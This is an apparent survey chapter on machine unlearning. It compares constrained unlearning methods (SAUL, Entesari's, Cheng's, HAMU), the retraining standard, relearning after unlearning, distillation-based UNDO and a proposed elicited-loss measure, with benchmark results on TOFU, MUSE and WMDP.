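TOFU is a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned models to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. A second language model judged the answers, and the researchers combined accuracy on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on world facts into one score. To test the threshold's effect, they added the multiplier rule to other methods and removed it from SAUL. Dual AdamW keeps separate optimiser records for forgetting and retention, and Sharp Min–Max also accounts for nearby parameters. The table shows the combined score without and with the rule for two sizes of Llama 3.2.

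| | 1B model, 1% forgotten | 1B model, 10% forgotten | 3B model, 1% forgotten | 3B model, 10% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.9 | 80.9 | 89.9 | 89.7 |
| Dual AdamW | 61.9 → 64.8 | 67.5 → 68.8 | 72.9 → 73.1 | 74.5 → 77.4 |
| Sharp Min–Max | 62.6 → 67.1 | 79.7 → 82.0 | 76.2 → 76.2 | 73.4 → 77.8 |
| SAUL | 57.3 → 72.8 | 68.7 → 76.9 | 79.2 → 82.2 | 75.6 → 83.9 |

The rule never lowered the score, and the models still answered few of the forget-set questions correctly. In the first column, most of SAUL's gain came from questions about real authors, where accuracy was 71% with the rule and 41% without it. On questions about the remaining invented authors, accuracy was 68% with the rule and 65% without it. This fits Choi and colleagues' explanation that unlimited forgetting spreads to related knowledge.

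Some of the gains may reflect weaker forgetting. For Dual AdamW on the larger model with 10% forgotten, the rule raised the share of forget-set questions the model answered correctly from 1.4% to 6.0%. None of the methods in the comparison simply stopped training the model to forget once the loss reached the threshold, so the results don't show whether adjusting a multiplier works better than stopping at that point.

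Sharp Min–Max with the rule outscored SAUL on the smaller model with 10% forgotten, 82.0 to 76.9. But when the researchers reworded the questions, Sharp Min–Max fell to 50.8 and SAUL only to 66.0. The original model also fell, to 69.5, so most of SAUL's drop was probably due to the rewording itself.

On WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge where guessing gives 25%, SAUL lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.7% to 26.8% on biology and from 44.0% to 25.1% on cybersecurity. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.1% to 54.2%. With BLUR, which has no threshold for forgetting, MMLU accuracy was 54.0% after similar forgetting, so the constraint made no clear difference to MMLU accuracy.

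MUSE tests whether a model has forgotten a body of text, here the Harry Potter books. The original model scored 59.4 out of 100 on questions about the books, and a model retrained without them still scored 28.9. SAUL brought the score down to 0.8. On questions about the material to keep, SAUL scored 48.3 and BLUR 48.4, compared with 66.9 for the original model and 74.5 for the retrained one. Choi and colleagues describe their aim as forgetting enough but no more than necessary, but SAUL forgot far too much by the standard of the retrained model.

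### How Choi and colleagues set K

SAUL's thresholds were 10 on TOFU, 0.0015 on WMDP, 55 on the Harry Potter books and 40 on a set of news articles. These numbers don't share a unit. On WMDP, for example, the researchers built on RMU, which measures forgetting from the network's internal activations. If the 55 were an average cross-entropy in nats per token, the model would typically give the correct token a probability of about 10⁻²⁴.

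Choi and colleagues chose each threshold by trying a range of values and keeping one that gave the forgetting they wanted while preserving other performance. On TOFU, they looked for answers that shared almost no wording with the reference answers. For SAUL without the adjustment for nearby parameters, this search gave a threshold of 30 when forgetting 1% of the data, far above the loss of 11.8 nats from guessing uniformly over 128,000 tokens. In practice, they tuned K much as other researchers tune λ. They acknowledge that the best threshold may depend on the data, model size and evaluation.

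They also propose a threshold with a direct meaning, the share of forget-set answers that the model fails to reproduce exactly under greedy decoding. For each token, they take the margin m, which is the probability of the right token minus that of the most likely alternative. They convert it into the score

φ(m) = 1 − ln(1 + e^(m/τ + 1)),

where τ is a small constant such as 0.1. This score is close to 1 when the model strongly prefers a wrong token, and it is never above 0 when the right token is ahead. The score of an answer is its highest token score, and the average over all answers can't exceed the share that the model gets wrong. An average of 0.95 therefore guarantees that at least 95% of the answers fail.

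This average penalises remembered answers much more heavily than cross-entropy does. With τ = 0.1, an answer the model gives with near certainty scores about −10. If the model has forgotten 99 out of 100 answers but still gives the last one with near certainty, the average is only (99 − 10)/100 = 0.89. However, the standard for forgetting a single answer is lenient, because one wrong token is enough. A model that leaves out an author's middle name has failed to reproduce the answer but can still identify the author.

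### Limits on damage instead

Entesari and colleagues put the constraint on the retain side. They make the predictions on the forget set as uniform as possible, subject to

L(M\*, R) ≤ (1 + a) L(M, R),

where M is the original model and a is the increase that the developer will tolerate. If the original retain loss is 0.30 nats and a is 0.1, the edited model's can be at most 0.33. Here the multiplier belongs to the retain loss. It grows when the damage exceeds the limit and can fall to zero when it doesn't, while the pressure to forget never switches off.

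When the task was to forget 10% of the authors in TOFU, their method scored 0.96 on a measure of forgetting for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. A model retrained without those authors scored 0.69, so the method again went well beyond the retrained model. The Llama model's general performance rose from 0.63 to 0.73. But Entesari and colleagues fixed the weight at 1 for all the methods they compared with theirs, so the comparison doesn't show how well those methods perform with a well-chosen weight. On a seven-billion-parameter model and news articles, their method's score on the material to keep fell from 0.56 to 0.40, below the scores of GradDiff, NPO and RMU, so a limit on retain loss evidently doesn't guarantee that a model's answers stay as good. In Choi and colleagues' tests of forgetting 1% of the authors, a model trained with the same method still answered 8% of the forget-set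 questions correctly, and 37% after the questions were reworded.

*Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the data to keep into examples closely related to the forget set and more remote ones. The first stage of training raises the loss on the forget set as far as possible while holding the loss on the remote examples at its original value. The second stage repairs the damage to the related examples by following the gradient that lowers the loss on them, after subtracting the parts that would change the loss on the forget set or the remote examples.

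In the simplest version of this repair, the average forget loss stayed constant but accuracy on the forget set rose. Suppose four forgotten images each have a loss of 5 nats. If the repair changes the losses to 0.1, 0.1, 9.9 and 9.9, the average is still 5, but the classifier now recognises two of the images. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues sort the losses from before and after the repair and penalise the squared differences between the two sorted lists, a form of Wasserstein distance. They prove that this limits the share of forgotten images that the classifier can recognise again. If the repair leaves the penalised measure of forgetting unchanged, the limit is about 4% with 20 classes, their usual settings and a starting loss of at least 8 nats on every image.

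The method was tested on a classifier that sorted images into 20 broad categories. The aim was to make the classifier forget aquarium fish without forgetting the four other kinds of fish.

| Accuracy on training images | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 3.6% | 98.4% |
| SCRUB | 4.5% | 58.7% | 82.7% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 0.0% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

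DELETE, one of the baseline methods, made the classifier misclassify nearly all fish. The classifier's average accuracy on the 99 kinds of image it was meant to keep recognising was still about 94.5%, because only four of them were fish. A constraint on average retain loss could allow similar damage for the same reason.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish two aims of forgetting, matching a retrained model and reducing performance as much as possible, and choose the second. This aim suits another of their tests, in which a classifier had learned to label toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal. Because there are only two labels, a classifier that never gives these sentences the mistaken label always gives them the right one. After forgetting, the classifier called 14% of these sentences normal on test data, down from 78%, while its accuracy on harmless sentences about the same people fell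 from 95% to 86%.

*GRIN+* (2026), which deals with medical data, looks for the smallest change to the parameters that raises the forget loss by at least a set amount while raising the retain loss by no more than a second set amount.

| | What training optimises | Constraint | What counts as removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Low retain loss | Forget loss at least K | Crossing a threshold at the lowest cost |
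| Entesari and colleagues | Uniform predictions on the forget set | Retain loss at most (1 + a) times the original | As much uncertainty as the limit on damage allows |
| Cheng and colleagues, first stage | High forget loss | Loss on remote examples unchanged | The worst possible performance on the target |
| *GRIN+* | Small change to the parameters | A minimum rise in forget loss and a maximum rise in retain loss | A set rise in loss within a set limit on damage |

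*GRIN+*'s formulation is closest to Li and colleagues' pair of conditions, though it allows some harm. The formulation in the first row is closest to their efficacy condition alone. None of the four formulations is designed to match a retrained model, although a developer could use such a model's loss as K in the first row.

### When a step can meet the constraint

When both the forget loss and the retain loss are constrained, there may be no solution. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, work out when this happens for a single small training step. Among steps of length at most R that raise the forget loss by at least Q, they look for the one that raises the retain loss least. If the step is small enough, each loss changes by approximately its gradient times the step, so the answer depends on the angle between the two gradients.

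Suppose both gradients have length 1 and Q is half the largest rise in forget loss a step of length R could achieve. If the angle between them is more than 120 degrees, ordinary training on the retain set raises the forget loss enough. Between 30 and 120 degrees, a step that combines the two gradients can meet the requirement without raising the retain loss. Below 30 degrees, the retain loss has to rise. For example, if the cosine of the angle is 0.95 and R is 0.1, raising the forget loss by 0.05 nats raises the retain loss by at least 0.02. With a stricter requirement, where Q is 90% of the largest possible rise, the retain loss has to rise at any angle below about 64 degrees.

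Chen and colleagues' algorithm, HAMU, checks the angle at each step and stops when any further forgetting would raise the retain loss. SAUL stops forgetting because the model has reached K, whereas HAMU can stop before the model gets there. A developer would then know that the next step towards K would raise the retain loss, and could decide whether to take it.

Chen and colleagues made the forget and retain sets of an image dataset more alike by mixing in images from the same classes. Their estimate of difficulty, the product of the two gradients, rose almost in proportion to the mixing. When the sets were very similar, most methods other than HAMU raised both losses or lowered both. In the hardest case, HAMU also raised the retain loss when the researchers switched off its stopping rule. They found a smaller difference in difficulty on TOFU, where the average was 0.00061 with paraphrases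 of the forget set in the retain set and 0.00040 without them.

A favourable first step doesn't show that K is within reach. Going from 2 to 5 nats in steps of 0.05 takes 60 steps, and Chen and colleagues found that unlearning became harder as it went on. The analysis also ignores curvature. If the original model is already at its best on the retain set, the retain gradient is zero and the method predicts no harm from a small step in any direction. The harm comes from the loss curving upwards further away, which the earlier proposition about pre-trained knowledge relies on.

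### Whether adjusting a weight can solve the constrained problem

SAUL's multiplier rule assumes that some value of λ leads to the solution of the constrained problem. For any fixed λ, the minimum of the Lagrangian is a lower bound on the lowest retain loss that the constraint allows. The *duality gap* is the difference between the highest of these bounds and that retain loss. In the example with parabolas, the gap is zero, and λ = 0.684 gives the model that reaches a forget loss of 5 with the least damage.

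A minimum forget loss can create a gap because it doesn't define a convex set. For example, one model might give tails a probability of one in a billion, and another might give heads that probability. On a fair coin, each has an average loss of 10.4 nats, but a model that averages their probabilities has a loss of 0.69 nats. With K = 5, the first two models satisfy the constraint and their average doesn't. A maximum retain loss doesn't have this problem, because averaging two models' probabilities never gives a loss above the average of their losses.

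Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, prove that the duality gap can still be zero. They study diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps. They look for the distribution of images closest to the original model's, subject to a minimum KL divergence from each unwanted distribution. The gap is zero if the search covers all suitable distributions over continuous outcomes and at least one of them exceeds every minimum divergence. The proof uses Lyapunov's convexity theorem, which shows that certain sets of achievable values are convex when no single outcome has positive probability.

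In one version of their problem, the solution subtracts λ times the unwanted distribution from the original and rescales the result. Suppose unwanted images make up 30% of a model's output and don't overlap with the others. With λ = 0.2, their share falls to (0.3 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 12.5%, and the divergence from the unwanted distribution rises from 1.20 to 2.08 nats. The other images keep their relative probabilities. A minimum divergence is equivalent to a threshold K on the loss, as in Allouah and colleagues' removal condition.

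If the duality gap is zero, a weighted objective with the right weight has the same solution as the constrained problem. Khalafi and colleagues still prefer thresholds, partly because a developer may want to remove several things at once. Equal weights can leave the harder targets less forgotten, while a separate threshold for each target requires the model to forget every one sufficiently. They tested this by removing three images from a model that generates celebrity faces. They compared the two methods at the same level of forgetting, measured by how similar the model's output was to whichever of the three images it still reproduced most closely. Separate thresholds changed the rest of the output less than equal weights did.

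The theorem doesn't extend directly to language models, because individual texts have positive probability and the proof doesn't cover that case. Even for images, a real network can't represent every distribution, and it may be unable to reach the ideal solution when wanted and unwanted material are closely entangled. Khalafi and colleagues list signs of this problem that a developer could watch for during training, such as a loss that stays on the wrong side of its threshold or a multiplier that keeps oscillating.

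## Whether high loss means that the behaviour is gone

Methods such as SAUL can raise a model's loss on a target distribution above K, the threshold Li and colleagues set for an effective removal. But a model with very high loss can still fail two tests that other researchers use. Some compare the edited model with one trained without the unwanted data, and others train the edited model a little further to see whether the behaviour comes back.

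### Matching a retrained model

Machine unlearning in its original sense starts with a list. The developer has a training set T, a forget set F inside it, and the remaining data R. Training involves chance, since the starting weights and the order of the examples vary, so training on R can produce many different models. Under the exact definition, which Yoon and colleagues adopt, a method unlearns F if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on R:

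Unlearn(Train(T), F) ~ Train(R),

where ~ means "has the same distribution as".

Approximate unlearning allows a distance of at most τ between the two distributions. A common version comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a calculation can reveal about any one person's data. It requires that for every set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε P(retrained model is in S) + δ,

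and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Let ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. If 10% of retrained models can complete a certain private sentence, then between about 9% and 11% of unlearned models must be able to complete it.

Neither definition sets a threshold on performance. Both judge a method over many possible runs, whereas a loss can be measured on a single model. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) describes such guarantees as impractical for language models, and most researchers compare outputs instead. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines unlearning as bringing a model's output probabilities as close as possible to those of the retrained model. This definition is weaker because it ignores what the weights contain, but an evaluator can test it on one pair of models.

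### Two cases in which the standards disagree

Suppose a model learned an author's birthplace from a page in the forget set. When a user asks where the author was born, the model gives the right city a probability of 0.9, which is a loss of 0.11 nats. A model retrained without the page spreads its probability over likely cities and gives the right one 0.05, which is a loss of 3.0 nats.

The developer teaches the original model to refuse every question about this author instead of retraining. The model now gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.999 and the right city 0.0009, so its loss is 7.0 nats. With K = 2, the refusal counts as an effective removal, but it fails the retraining standard because the retrained model nearly always names a city and the refusing model almost never does. The knowledge is also still in the model, which names the right city 90% of the time in the rare cases where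 it doesn't refuse. An evaluator who supplies the opening words "The author was born in" could therefore get the answer almost as easily as before.

In the opposite case, the forget set is an article stating that a company has its head office in Lyon. No other training text states this, but the remaining data include the company's job advertisements, nearly all for posts in Lyon. A model retrained without the article infers the answer and gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.8, a loss of 0.22 nats. An unlearned model that matches it exactly meets the retraining standard, but its loss is below K = 2, so it still has the behaviour of naming the head office. Yoon and colleagues accept this result. They hold that a model may answer from data that nobody asked to delete, and that a developer who still wants it not to answer is setting a policy on what the model may disclose.

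Once a model's loss on the forget set (the data to be removed) exceeds that of the oracle, a model retrained without that data, raising the loss further doesn't bring the model closer to the oracle. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) reports privacy leakage on a scale where the oracle scores zero and a positive score means the forget set is less familiar to the model than text it never saw. Its method, SHIFT, is designed to stop at the oracle. It moves a fine-tuned model part of the way back to its weights before fine-tuning, briefly retrains it on the data to keep, and uses the resulting change in predictions to estimate where the oracle lies. In a simplified linear analysis, each shrink-and-retrain step closes a fixed fraction of the distance to the oracle. Because SHIFT needs the weights from before fine-tuning, it doesn't apply to knowledge learned in pre-training.

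Similar scores on the forget and retain sets can also hide large differences from the retrained model. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, drew a smooth curve through the space of possible weights between two models that RMU had edited to forget news articles. Along the curve, the models' scores for forgetting the articles and for keeping other knowledge hardly changed, but their privacy leakage, which compares them with a retrained model, varied between −100 and +100.

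### What "unlearning" should mean

In a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Yoon and colleagues argue for keeping the term "machine unlearning" for the retraining standard. Their main reason is that researchers often say they aim to delete the influence of data, but then report success when the model stops giving the reference answers, which a refusal can achieve. Yoon and colleagues find this mismatch in how researchers use four leading benchmarks: the three already mentioned and RWKU, which tests whether a model has forgotten real-world knowledge.

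| Benchmark | Is there a comparison with a retrained model? | What scores well | Yoon and colleagues' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Yes | Right and wrong answers have similar relative probabilities to those in the retrained model | Close to the retraining standard, but several later papers leave out the retrained model |
| MUSE | For privacy leakage | Leakage like the retrained model's, and little overlap in wording with the forgotten text | Only the leakage test directly measures a match |
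| RWKU | No | The model doesn't reveal the knowledge under many kinds of question | A test of how robustly a model suppresses knowledge |
| WMDP | No | Low accuracy on hazardous questions | A test of suppressing a capability, with no defined set of data to delete |

SAUL scores far below the retrained model on the Harry Potter questions in MUSE. That is an excellent result if the goal is to score as low as possible, but a poor one if the goal is to match the retrained model.

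Yoon and colleagues also worry about what they call derived capabilities. In their example, a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and later has to make its model unlearn it. A model that refuses to answer the problems used in training would pass a test on those problems. Under the retraining standard, the evaluator must also check whether the model's skill at new problems has fallen to the level of a model that never saw the reasoning.

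The retraining standard can contradict the loss-based one. If D contains only the listed problems, new problems fall outside it, so the specificity condition forbids any rise in loss on them, while the retraining standard may require one. A developer could avoid the conflict by adding new problems to D, but would then need to know in advance which skills came from the unauthorised data.

Prenkaj and colleagues leave a language model's weights unchanged and attach small gates that dampen selected neurons when the input concerns a forgotten topic. On RWKU's adversarial questions, the gated model recalled 5.2% of the target knowledge, compared with 25.0% for the strongest alternative. They conclude that "the knowledge is gone, not merely harder to reach". But anyone who can delete the gates can restore the original model exactly, so although the low recall is good evidence about what the gated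 model writes, it is no evidence that the knowledge has left the weights.

One objection to the paper's proposal is that retraining a large model for every deletion request is too expensive. Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal can be well defined even if it is hard to reach, and that researchers can compare against a stated substitute, such as the last copy of the model saved before it was trained on the data. They would also accept labels such as "behaviour unlearning" if each came with its own guarantee and reference model.

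Work on removing dangerous capabilities implies a different reply. As with insults, a developer who wants a model to lose its knowledge of biological weapons often can't list the texts that taught it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the target texts, but 56% of the texts it flags are harmless. Even a perfect list might not be enough, because a model could infer the dangerous knowledge from the rest of its training data, as in the Lyon example. The retraining standard would allow this, but the developer wants the knowledge gone whatever its source.

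Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, therefore treat the forget set as a collection of examples of an ability, which need not come from the training data. This is much closer to Li and colleagues' definition. They acknowledge that it differs from the definition used in privacy research, and Yoon and colleagues call capability removal valuable. The disagreement is largely about terminology. A person who asks a company to delete their data cares where the model's knowledge came from, while a developer worried about weapons cares what the model can do, including what it could do again after a little more training.

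### Relearning

People relearn material that they seem to have forgotten faster than they first learned it, an effect that Hermann Ebbinghaus described in the nineteenth century and psychologists call savings. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in speech recognition models trained on one language and then switched to another. After a model first trained on German had received 4,000 updates in French, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of German text from audio had fallen to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% it would get by ignoring the audio. Yet models relearned their lost language 14% faster than models that had never been trained on that language learned it. The advantage depended on the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound.

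A saving of 14% is modest, and nobody had tried to make these models forget. The gold standard for deliberate removal in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is that restoring a capability should be about as hard as creating it in a model that never had it. According to the report, making restoration only somewhat harder would still reduce risk, especially for models that users can reach only through the developer's servers.

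Lee and colleagues tested whether matching an oracle's outputs is enough to meet that standard. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean. Their oracle had the same design but was trained only on the English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's predictions on both English and Korean text, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. At that point, the bilingual model was about as bad at Korean as a model that had never learned the language. They also trained a second model, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle in the same way.

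The researchers next trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. They repeated this with several training settings and recorded the best result at each step, so that a poorly chosen setting wouldn't make a model look resistant to relearning. The formerly bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the oracle did. The student that started from random weights relearned at about the oracle's speed.

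An arithmetic version gave the same pattern. The models had to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division. The measure was the share of problems they answered correctly.

This result is a problem for any standard based only on outputs. Before relearning, the formerly bilingual model passed the loss-based test at any K that the oracle clearly passed, and it came very close to meeting Ren and colleagues' version of the retraining standard. It would have failed the exact definition, which compares whole models, but it was further training that revealed the difference. Comparing it with the random student suggests an explanation. Both learned the same outputs, but only the formerly bilingual model had weights that once encoded Korean, and the imitation training seems to have left much of that encoding in place.

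### Distillation and UNDO

Developers already make smaller, cheaper models by distillation, which trains a student on a teacher's output probabilities. Lee and colleagues tested whether distillation would still help without an oracle, using a teacher that had gone through ordinary unlearning. They applied GradDiff, RMU or MaxEnt (which trains a model towards uniform predictions on the forget set), then distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialised student. The students relearned the forgotten abilities much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

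The quality of the teacher affected how well the student resisted relearning. On arithmetic, the MaxEnt teacher had 80% accuracy on the problems to keep and 1.3% on those to forget, while the RMU teacher had 62% and 6.8%. The student distilled from the RMU teacher resisted relearning less than the other students did, but more than its teacher.

Distilling into a new network costs a lot of compute, so the researchers also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs". It starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

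damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise.

With α = 0 the student keeps all the old weights, and with α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. The student is then trained by distillation until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on what it should keep, or has gone through the training data once. A larger α makes the removed behaviour harder to relearn, but distillation then takes more compute.

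The researchers measured UNDO's benefit as the share of the gap between ordinary unlearning and data filtering that it closed. For example, if relearning brings accuracy back to 90% after ordinary unlearning, 30% after filtering and 45% after UNDO, UNDO has closed (90 − 45)/(90 − 30) = 75% of the gap. For Korean, this share rose roughly in line with the compute used. For arithmetic, clear improvements began only at an α of about 0.55.

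At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data. The saving in compute is fairly small, but the saving in labels is much larger. For the model trained on two billion tokens, UNDO needs labels for 200,000 tokens, whereas a perfect filter would have to check all two billion.

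The results on a more realistic model were weaker. On Gemma-2-2B and the hazardous questions in WMDP, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the score for general knowledge by an average of 4.88 percentage points. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the results were weaker because distillation repaired the model too little, as it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. That is plausible, but they didn't test it with more data.

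### Elicited loss

We can extend the loss-based definition to cover relearning. Let B(M, b) be the set of models that an evaluator can reach from M with a budget b, such as a number of training tokens. The *elicited loss* is the lowest loss on D among them:

L_b(M, D) = min L(M′, D) over all M′ in B(M, b).

L_b is the ordinary loss when the budget b is zero, and it never rises as b increases. Removal at budget b requires L_b(M\*, D) > K and the same specificity condition as before.

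If the edited model has the same architecture as the original, an evaluator with an unlimited budget could always restore the original weights, which gave a loss below K. No edit would then count as a removal, so a claim of removal has to include a budget.

The table shows invented losses, in nats, for a model that is meant to forget a language. The suppressed model was edited to have a very high initial loss, and the oracle was never trained on the language.

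| Further training, in tokens | None | 0.5 million | 10 million | 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Suppressed model | 9.0 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Oracle | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 2.8 |

With K = 4, the suppressed model lacks the behaviour only if nobody trains it further. The oracle lacks it up to 10 million tokens but has it after 200 million, though it had nothing to recover. At that budget the training data are teaching the language from scratch, so a loss below K says nothing about what an edit left behind. The oracle's own elicited loss is a natural threshold because it shows how much the extra training can teach a model that has no hidden knowledge. A removal is then as deep as possible if

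L_b(M\*, D) ≥ L_b(oracle, D)

at every budget. The suppressed model passes this test before further training and fails it at all three budgets afterwards.

An experiment with image classifiers shows why the comparison is needed. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tried to restore a missing class to classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In one relearning test, even classifiers retrained without the class went from 0% to an average of about 66% accuracy on it, so recovery alone does not show that a classifier had kept its knowledge of the class.

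Researchers can measure a model's loss after a fixed amount of further training, or how much training it needs to reach a chosen loss. Shilov and colleagues took the second approach with models of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They measured how many tokens of biology text each model needed before its loss on biology fell to that of a model trained on everything. A model edited with RMU needed 13 million tokens. A model trained without articles labelled as biology needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well needed 92 million. Their own method confines what the model learns from biology text to a small part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. The resulting model also needed 92 million tokens, but it was slightly worse at general text, and some of its resistance to relearning could come from being a weaker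 learner.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained each model on about half a million tokens and recorded the lowest loss it reached. In models with 800 million parameters, this training mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt. It had much less effect on models trained on filtered data, and on models whose knowledge of a dangerous field was stored in a separate, switched-off module. These results confirm the contrast that Lee and colleagues found, in models eight times larger than theirs and for knowledge of virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics.

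Roland and colleagues also found that the ability became harder to elicit from filtered models as they grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Part of this trend comes from the fixed budget of half a million tokens. If the proportions of data in their 800-million-parameter experiment held at every size, that budget would be about 20% of the text on each field for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. They note that a larger budget should partly restore the ability even in filtered models.

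An oracle's quality also depends on the labels used to filter its training data. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, the filtered models learned much of the unwanted material from the unlabelled half. On average, they predicted the forgotten fields as well as the full model had after 85% of its training. For models with separate modules, the figure was only 60%. An edited model could therefore have a higher loss on those fields than a badly filtered "oracle" and still retain the ability.

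### What the budget should measure

Tokens are a convenient unit, but the same number of tokens can contain very different amounts of information. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure how much information a model absorbs during fine-tuning. For each training example, they take the model's loss just before it trains on that example and subtract the final model's average loss on new examples. The sum of these differences is the excess description length.

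Suppose two models start with a loss of 5 nats per example and end at 0.5 after training on a thousand examples. The first model's loss falls steadily to 0.5 over the first ten examples, while the second's takes all thousand. The loss above 0.5, summed over the examples, is about 22 nats (32 bits) for the first model and about 2,250 nats (3,200 bits) for the second. The first model probably had the ability already and needed only a hint, while the second had to learn it. The starting loss doesn't show this difference, because it is the same for both models. The sum still needs careful interpretation, because a model may spend its first few examples learning the expected format of the answers.

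Even very small budgets can expose a shallow edit. Suppose an edit lowers the total probability of all Korean tokens from nearly 1 to one in a million but keeps their relative probabilities. The loss on Korean text rises by almost 14 nats, but adding one constant to the scores of all Korean tokens would undo nearly all of that rise. To avoid being misled by such edits, Shilov and colleagues fit a correction of this kind to each token's score before they report a loss, so in effect they report an elicited loss with a tiny budget. SAUL uses a similar idea during training, when it checks the forget loss under small changes to the weights.

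A budget could also be a distance in weight space, but the distance between an edited model and the original is a poor guide to how well the edit will last. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a random or destructive change can move the weights a long way, and so seem robust by this measure, while ruining the model. This is another reason to keep the specificity condition, because a model too damaged to learn anything would have a high elicited loss on every subject.

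The loss after an edit doesn't predict the elicited loss well either. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that methods with similar accuracy on the forget set differed in how much accuracy returned after relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) found methods for image classifiers that came close to a retrained model's scores but were easier to reverse.

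An evaluator can try only some of the possible ways to train a model, so the elicited loss they measure is an upper bound on the true minimum. A low loss therefore proves that the behaviour is within reach, but a high loss shows only that the evaluator's attempts failed, and a better method might succeed with the same budget.

### Suppression before deeper forgetting

Cheng and Amiri offer some evidence on where along an edit the different kinds of forgetting appear. They took the weights of an original model and an unlearned one and mixed them in varying proportions:

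θ(t) = (1 − t) × original weights + t × unlearned weights.

The mixed model is the original model at t = 0 and the unlearned one at t = 1. As t increased, it behaved almost like the original for much of the way. On MUSE, its ability to reproduce the forgotten text word for word then declined before its ability to answer questions about the content did. On TOFU, its answers stopped resembling the reference answers before its probabilities came to resemble those of a retrained model. Cheng and Amiri describe this pattern as suppressing first and unlearning later.

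If K is a threshold for the loss on the exact wording of the text to be forgotten, an edit could raise the loss above K while the model can still answer questions about the content. Including reworded questions in D would catch some of these cases.

The finding concerns a straight line between two finished models, so it doesn't show that training passes through the same stages in the same order. The later stage may also fall short of full removal. When Cheng and Amiri drew straight lines from unlearned models to retrained ones, the scores for forgetting changed unevenly along the line for every method they tested except NPO. They take this to suggest that most methods work by a different mechanism from retraining. They also found that models unlearned with NPO quickly recovered hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity when trained on ordinary Wikipedia text. Averaging the weights of several unlearned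 models made this recovery much weaker. Measuring elicited loss at points along the line from the original model would show whether the later stage of forgetting also makes the knowledge harder to relearn.
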